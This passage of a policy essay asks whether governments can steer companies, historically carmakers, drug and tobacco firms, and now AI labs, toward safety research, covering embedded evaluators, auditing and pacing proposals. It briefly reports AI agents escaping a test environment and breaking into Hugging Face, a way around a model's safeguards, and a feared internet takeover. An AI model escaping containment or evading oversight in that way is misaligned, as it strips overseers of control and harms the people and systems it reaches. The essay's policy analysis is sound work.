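The EPA, industry and Congress called on the institute to settle the dispute. Harvard and the American Cancer Society gave their data to a team that had not worked on either study, led by the Canadian statistician Daniel Krewski. The team first compared samples of the data with the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the calculations. It then tried other statistical methods and added factors that the original researchers had left out.

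In 2000 the team confirmed the main findings, with two complications. Deaths were linked to sulphur dioxide as well as to particles, and the effect of particles was stronger among people with less education. The motor industry had paid half of the institute's core budget, yet the institute strengthened the case for rules that would cost the industry money.

The argument continued after the reanalysis. In January 2021, the Trump administration's EPA adopted a rule that could have excluded the Six Cities study by giving less weight to studies whose data outsiders could not check. A court struck it down within weeks. Still, opponents of the limits had to attack the confidentiality of the data rather than the calculations, which an independent team had already checked.

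The institute still publishes results that its sponsors might not like. In 2025 it reported that national limits on exhaust had probably reduced the number of babies born early or underweight, but that local measures against traffic jams had made little difference.

Some of the same companies behaved differently when they controlled the research. In 2014 a group set up by Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW paid an American laboratory to expose monkeys to exhaust from a diesel Volkswagen. The car contained the software that Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests, and the group never published the study.

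### How cigarette makers used research

In December 1953, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met to plan a response. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John Hill, who ran a public relations firm, convinced them that funding science was better than shunning it. The next month they advertised in 448 newspapers, promising joint research on smoking and health. Like EPRI, their new research committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research, pooled an industry's money in response to outside pressure.

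The council had a board of respected scientists and gave grants to universities, but much of the money went to general questions about disease rather than to whether cigarettes caused it. It also had a separate category of "special projects", and the Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003) alleged that the companies' lawyers recommended which of these to approve. In an earlier lawsuit, a plaintiff presented evidence that the companies had moved research that might show smoking was harmful into this secret category (SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects*).

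People inside the industry understood the purpose. In a 1972 memo that SourceWatch quotes, a public relations specialist described a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". At the end of the 1970s, an international tobacco group's own medical working party called the group's plan to pursue only favourable research "unethical" and "downright stupid", according to *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*. The group's board disbanded the working party in 1979.

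The cigarette companies also had reason to limit what they learned in their own laboratories. *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry* (Gottlieb, Sweda and Guardino, 2005) describes the government's claim that the companies had agreed to restrict their biological research to avoid producing evidence against themselves. The companies denied wrongdoing and said they had researched safer cigarettes and sold some. But at Philip Morris in the early 1980s, Victor DeNoble found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, a sign that it is addictive. The company stopped him from publishing and closed his laboratory in 1984.

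The council defended itself by pointing to research it had funded that linked smoking to disease (its court filing, on the Department of Justice website). Many of its grants probably did pay for honest science. But the grants also let the companies say for decades that they were still investigating, so even good research helped them delay. In 2006 a federal court found that the companies had defrauded the public, and higher courts left most of the ruling in place (Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*). A settlement with the states had already dissolved the council in 1998, and the 2006 ruling banned the companies from creating anything like it again.

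The US government had meanwhile tried to work with the industry. In 1968 the National Cancer Institute set up a group to develop a less hazardous cigarette and invited company scientists to help plan the research. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* explains that officials assumed the companies wanted to sell safer cigarettes. The companies also knew more than the institute about how cigarettes worked and would have to manufacture any new design. Many people were going to keep smoking, so it was reasonable to try to make cigarettes less harmful.

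The companies changed their cigarettes mainly in ways that lowered the tar and nicotine measured by smoking machines. The share of American cigarettes with low tar readings rose from 2.0% in 1967 to 81.9% in 1998. The Institute of Medicine's *Clearing the Smoke* (2001) concluded that disease had not fallen in proportion to the readings, partly because smokers changed how they smoked to get more nicotine. Some of the new cigarettes also contained higher concentrations of certain carcinogens. Manufacturers had designed their products for the test, as carmakers did with crash tests, but a low-tar label could also persuade a worried smoker not to quit.

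The search for a safe cigarette faded in the 1980s. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* attributes this to technical failures and to lawyers' fears that a safer brand would make the others look dangerous in court. The paper also found that cigarette makers had influenced some of the recommendations in *Clearing the Smoke*. The book's conclusion about low-tar cigarettes went against the companies' interests despite this influence, which makes that conclusion more credible.

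### Who controlled the research

The cases differ most in who could decide what to study and what to reveal:

| Case | Who chose the questions | Who held the data | Were the results published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental safety cars | The US government set targets, and makers chose their designs | Mostly the makers | Partly, at conferences |
| Crash ratings | The government | The government | Yes |
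| Medicines for children | The FDA, usually after a company's proposal | The company, with a copy for the FDA | On labels, but often not in journals |
| Health Effects Institute | An independent committee | Independent researchers | Yes |
| Council for Tobacco Research | Its scientific board, but companies and lawyers for special projects | Grantees, or the companies for special projects | Selectively |
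| Less hazardous cigarettes | The cancer institute, with company advice | The institute and its contractors | Yes, but not the companies' own research |

Company money alone does not explain why the tobacco research went wrong. The motor industry paid half the costs of the Health Effects Institute, and drug companies paid for the trials that led to warnings about antidepressants. In both cases, someone outside the companies had the data and could publish the findings. The tobacco council had a scientific board, but this was not enough protection because the companies could bypass it.

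Publishing the research did not help when researchers were asking the wrong question. The cancer institute published its work on less hazardous cigarettes, but this subject suited an industry that wanted people to keep smoking.

Cigarette makers also had more to lose. A carmaker that learned its cars were dangerous could strengthen them, and an engine maker could clean up its exhaust. A drug company could usually keep selling a drug to adults no matter what a trial in children found. No cigarette company knew how to make its main product safe, so honest research threatened nearly all of its sales. The Health Effects Institute's rules might not have worked for tobacco, because the companies could have refused to pay for research they did not control.

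## Whether the historical record carries over to AI labs

Governments have persuaded carmakers, drug companies and engine makers to study the harms of their own products, often for little public money. The argument that they could do the same with AI labs has six premises:

1. Governments with small research budgets have changed what companies researched.
2. Governments today have comparable powers over AI labs.
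3. Safety research pays labs enough, or nearly enough, that a modest push would lead them to do more of it.
4. Outsiders can tell a real change from relabelling.
5. Governments would use their powers for safety, and would keep doing so.
6. The change would come soon enough to matter.

If all six premises are true, governments could redirect lab effort toward safety without outspending the labs. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six are true would be only about 26%. They are not really independent, since a government that cared about safety for years would probably also pay for better checks. If some are only partly true, a government might still get a smaller or slower change.

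### Whether small budgets ever changed company research

The best evidence comes from the American vaccine policies, the threatened tax on electricity and the extra months of monopoly for drugs studied in children. The government did not pay for the research in any of these cases.

The premise requires only that steering has sometimes worked, and researchers measured the vaccine effect carefully. The premise can hold even if a sceptic is right that people remember the successes and that companies often did what they would have done anyway, as the Japanese chipmakers in the VLSI project mostly did.

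A bigger problem is that the companies already knew how to do what the government wanted. Drug companies knew how to run trials, and utilities knew how to pay dues to an institute. The record is therefore better evidence that governments can steer labs towards doing more testing and building better safeguards, which labs already know how to do, than that they can steer labs towards a discovery.

### A government with MITI's powers

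Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had lost some of its powers by 1970, but it could still restrict computer imports and many foreign transactions, influence public purchases, offer research subsidies and protect cartels. In a hypothetical modern version, the US government has equivalent powers and asks Anthropic to double safety's share of its research compute from 6% to 12%. If spending is proportional to compute, this would take about $1.2 billion a year from capability research. It is unclear how many of these powers the government could lose before Anthropic refused.

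If the government controlled labs' access to new chips, it would get its way. A lab could hold out longer than a cotton mill without cotton, because its existing chips would keep running, but it would fall behind. If a lab got no new chips while a rival that started with the same compute tripled its own in a year, the lab would have 58% of the rival's compute after six months and a third after a year.

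Without that power, the government could still threaten foreign sales. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic has roughly $18 billion a year left for research and everything else after the cost of serving customers. If the company were sure the government would act, losing its foreign customers would cost more than complying if they brought in over 7% of its revenue. If it put the chance at one in ten, they would have to bring in about two thirds of revenue for the expected loss to exceed the cost of complying.

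If the government could only stop buying, Anthropic would refuse to comply, because its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, or about 1% of a year's research spending. It might comply if military contractors had to drop it too, because that could cost it billions. With only subsidies left, the government would get roughly the research it paid for. An exemption from competition law might achieve more, because labs would like to agree on limits together but cannot be sure this is legal. With none of these powers, officials could probably get labs to sign a statement. On these rough figures, a lab would stop complying once the government could no longer threaten its supply of chips or a large part of its sales.

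The US government has already used two such threats against Anthropic: the export directive and the supply-chain designation. It may also be able to act through the cloud companies that rent computers to the labs. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts reports that Amazon's cloud business alerted officials to a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model before the government restricted access to the model. The article argues that the dispute left unclear who has the authority to decide whether a lab may release a model.

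American powers are therefore at least as strong as MITI's, but the government has used them to control sales and military use, not to redirect research. Its testing agreements aim to improve products, though NIST describes the improvements as voluntary. A lab could also sue if officials used a security power to demand research. A trade group sued MITI over an export refusal and won in a Tokyo court in 1969.

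The government also depends on the labs in a way MITI never depended on any one cotton mill. The Pentagon wants the labs' models, and roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Officials would hesitate to carry out a threat against the labs if doing so could set off a crash.

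Most other governments have much less power over the leading labs. China is an exception, at least with its own companies, but The Cairo Review warns that a lab under tight state control could lose its best researchers and fall behind.

MITI also had an example to follow, because in the early 1970s Japanese companies were catching up with IBM. When MITI moved beyond existing technology with the Fifth Generation project, it committed itself to an approach that fell out of favour. AI labs have no safe superintelligent system to copy. In November 2026 the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that nobody yet knew how to make a model reliably do what its developers want (Faisal 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Officials with all of MITI's powers could make a lab spend more on this problem, but they could not tell it what to build.

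NIST could run a useful encryption contest without knowing which designs would survive, because everyone can recognise a broken code. A government can run a similar contest for AI safeguards, since testers can tell whether they have got past them, but nobody has an equally clear test of whether a model is aligned.

### Whether labs would welcome a rule that binds their rivals

Some lab leaders have asked governments to slow them down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for a slowdown because AI was speeding up AI research and because, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. He proposed that each lab let outside evaluators work inside the company, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments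 then seek a global agreement. He noted that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law for frontier AI based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

Other labs have expressed similar views. That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development, and Axios reports that OpenAI helped write the petition. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours.

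A simple calculation shows why a company might want a law against its own conduct. Suppose two labs each make $10 billion if both race. If both slow down, they avoid expensive accidents and make $11 billion each. But if only one slows down, it makes $5 billion and its rival makes $13 billion. Whatever the other does, each lab makes more by racing, so both race. A fine of more than $5 billion for racing would make slowing down the better choice for each lab, so both would slow down and make $11 billion without paying the fine.

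Figures in Amodei's second essay, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), suggest how much rivalry matters. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The law Amodei proposes would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. Häggström, who wants the labs to stop altogether, considers the 14-day wait almost worthless and thinks a company that might destroy the world should slow down whether or not its rivals do.

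Besides the 14 days, Anthropic has acted alone in delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Parekh cites Reuters for an 8% rise in the company's share price on the morning of the announcement. The rise suggests that investors did not panic, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

Labs still have strong commercial reasons to keep racing. Anthropic has committed to spending more than $895 billion on computing in the coming years and needs fast-growing revenue to pay for it. American labs and officials also worry that Chinese developers would catch up if they slowed down. Trent argues, more cynically, that slowing the frontier protects the companies already there. If so, there is reason to distrust the details of their proposals, but the leading labs would also be more willing to accept a rule.

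The main weakness of this evidence for steering is that a lab can slow down without doing more safety research. It could wait 90 days and spend that time on products. Amodei says that labs should use the time for alignment, and the waiting period might also help because it would bar a lab from using its best model for capability research but not for safety research. For a few weeks, safety teams would have a tool that their colleagues lacked. Still, none of the five principles sets an amount for safety research. Although the essays are good evidence that labs would accept common limits on speed, they are only weak evidence that labs are close to moving money into safety.

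### Whether outsiders could check

One lab has recently given evaluators much better access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access similar to that of employees and would publish its results. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen people and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of the models. It studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but an auditor could use the same kinds of records to measure the share of research devoted to safety.

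The visit produced some disagreement, which is a good sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public statement did not show how close the estimate was to two.

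METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted from the public version most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, and METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But readers cannot check METR's reasoning, so they have to trust its judgement.

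Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even this trust is misplaced. METR shares a research centre with some lab employees and admits that its staff have strong social ties to the labs' staff. It also has too few people for the job. During its stay at Anthropic, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff in a company of 5,300. Above all, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

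Evaluators also need employees to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI has made it less certain that they will. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They published a letter a week later and OpenAI answered the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

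ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

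Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI has not published the details. A company has to protect its secrets and cannot let each employee decide what to share. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the remaining staff may now be afraid to talk to evaluators. A law that listed what employees may tell an evaluator would protect both sides better than a company policy.

An auditor could tell whether a lab had really changed its research or only relabelled it, but would need a fixed definition of safety research, several years of compute records and the right to publish the share of compute used for safety research. The carmakers who funded the Health Effects Institute accepted a very similar arrangement. No lab has yet given outsiders the right to publish this figure, and no law requires labs to do so.

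### Whether governments would keep asking for safety

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out his plan for an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to reach it in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations". A government that took this warning seriously would want more research, but Burnham's plan sets no target for it.

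Governments have made similar appeals before and then dropped them. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how quickly this happened in the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. The G7's 2023 code of conduct encouraged AI developers to invest in safety research, but its main statement on AI in 2025 did not contain the word "safety." In the same period, the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability, and Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

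Kraus attributes much, but not all, of the retreat to the Trump administration. In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's AI law to general-purpose models. It opposed binding rules for them in late 2023, after the French company Mistral had raised €105 million and one of its founders, a former minister, had warned that strict rules could kill the company. Governments that want a successful domestic AI industry have a reason to regulate it lightly.

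Then the American position shifted again. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described that May's new testing agreements as a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. In September the president both signed a safety accord and called warnings about AI a hoax. A lab planning a multi-year research programme could not have relied on any of these positions.

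Governments can be steadier when they hand a task to an institution. NIST ran its encryption contest under three presidents, and the Health Effects Institute has lasted since 1980. The EU's AI Act will remain in force until legislators change it. Further accidents would probably keep attention on safety research, although labs might focus on the most recent failure. At present, the American government has power over the labs but keeps changing its aim, and the British government has little power over them despite having a clear aim.

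### Whether the change would come in time

Companies in earlier cases responded quickly, but results took much longer:

| Government act | First response | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| MITI asks computer makers to form groups, April 1971 | Three groups by November 1971 | New computers from 1974 |
| Senators give electric utilities a year to act, March 1972 | EPRI opens in January 1973 | More than 900 projects by early 1978 |
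| NIST calls for new encryption designs, December 2016 | 82 designs within a year | First finished standards in August 2024 |

With AI, governments may not have three to eight years. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. At double the speed, three years would bring as much progress as six did before. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz extrapolates from METR's findings that AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year, though he calls the extrapolation naive.

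Legislatures are slow by comparison. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

Labs can redirect research much faster than the older industries could. An electric utility had to hire engineers and build equipment, while a lab can move computing power from one project to another within days. AI agents also do more of the work. According to Faisal, OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September 2026 at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. If those agents can speed up safety research as much as capability research, a lab could do a lot of safety research in a year. But people still have to judge whether the results are right, and experts who can do that are scarce.

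The timing objection is strongest against slow methods, such as a new research institute or a standard that takes eight years. It is weaker against a request for computing power, which a lab could meet almost immediately. A law that slowed capability research would give every other measure more time to work.

### Binding law or public money instead

Some people think steering is too weak and only binding law would be enough, and the historical record partly supports them. The threat to tax electricity worked because Congress could have carried it out, and the FDA's power to require studies in children now produces more new information on drug labels than its voluntary incentive. A law also covers every lab, so complying doesn't put any lab at a disadvantage to its rivals.

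Supporters of law disagree about what kind is needed. Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and he thinks that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but argues that liability alone would not give labs enough incentive to be careful. One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Amodei thinks a takeover of the internet could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which might be far more than a lab could pay.

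Legislators can order a lab to run a test or hire an auditor, but they cannot order it to discover how to align a model. If they required labs to spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety, labs would have a strong reason to relabel other work as safety research. Binding law is therefore most useful for what steering does not provide, such as access for auditors and protection for employees who talk to them.

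The case for large public funding is stronger when it is compared with the labs' safety spending rather than their total budgets. By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic spends about $1.2 billion a year on safety research. If the leading labs together spent four times that, which is only a guess, the total would be about $5 billion, the same as the American pledge for AI in science. A rich government could therefore match the labs' safety spending, though not their total research spending. It could also fund subjects that no company would.

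Money alone would not buy access to the newest models or quickly produce more experienced researchers. If the labs raised the share of their spending that goes to safety towards the third that Bengio and his co-authors asked for, public funding would also have to grow several times over to keep up.

### The case against steering at all

Others think governments should leave research to the researchers. Officials usually know less about a technology than the people developing it, and they find it hard to admit a mistake. Japan's MITI kept working towards its 1,000-processor machine while neural networks were becoming more promising elsewhere, and the US National Cancer Institute spent years helping cigarette makers look for a safer cigarette. Established companies may also use official guidance to benefit themselves, as Japanese firms did with their cartels.

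Governments can also use their power over the labs for purposes other than safety. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on limits that the company considered part of safety. The Cairo Review adds that each new power the US government gains over the labs makes freely available models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who do not want to depend on decisions in Washington.

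A more moderate view is that governments should act only where markets fail. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, attributes this view to Amodei and draws on his advice to "intervene as surgically as possible." It also reports that start-ups doubt whether an exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue protects them from the cost of new rules.

This principle supports some steering of AI labs, because safety research that mainly benefits outsiders and rivals is a standard example of market failure. It rules out a plan like the Fifth Generation project, in which officials choose the method. It would allow officials to set a problem, let the labs decide how to solve it and pay for independent tests.

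Governments also influence AI research without trying to. Military contracts reward labs for developing some abilities, and faster permits for data centres make larger models cheaper to train. A government that refused to steer labs towards safety would still push them in other directions.
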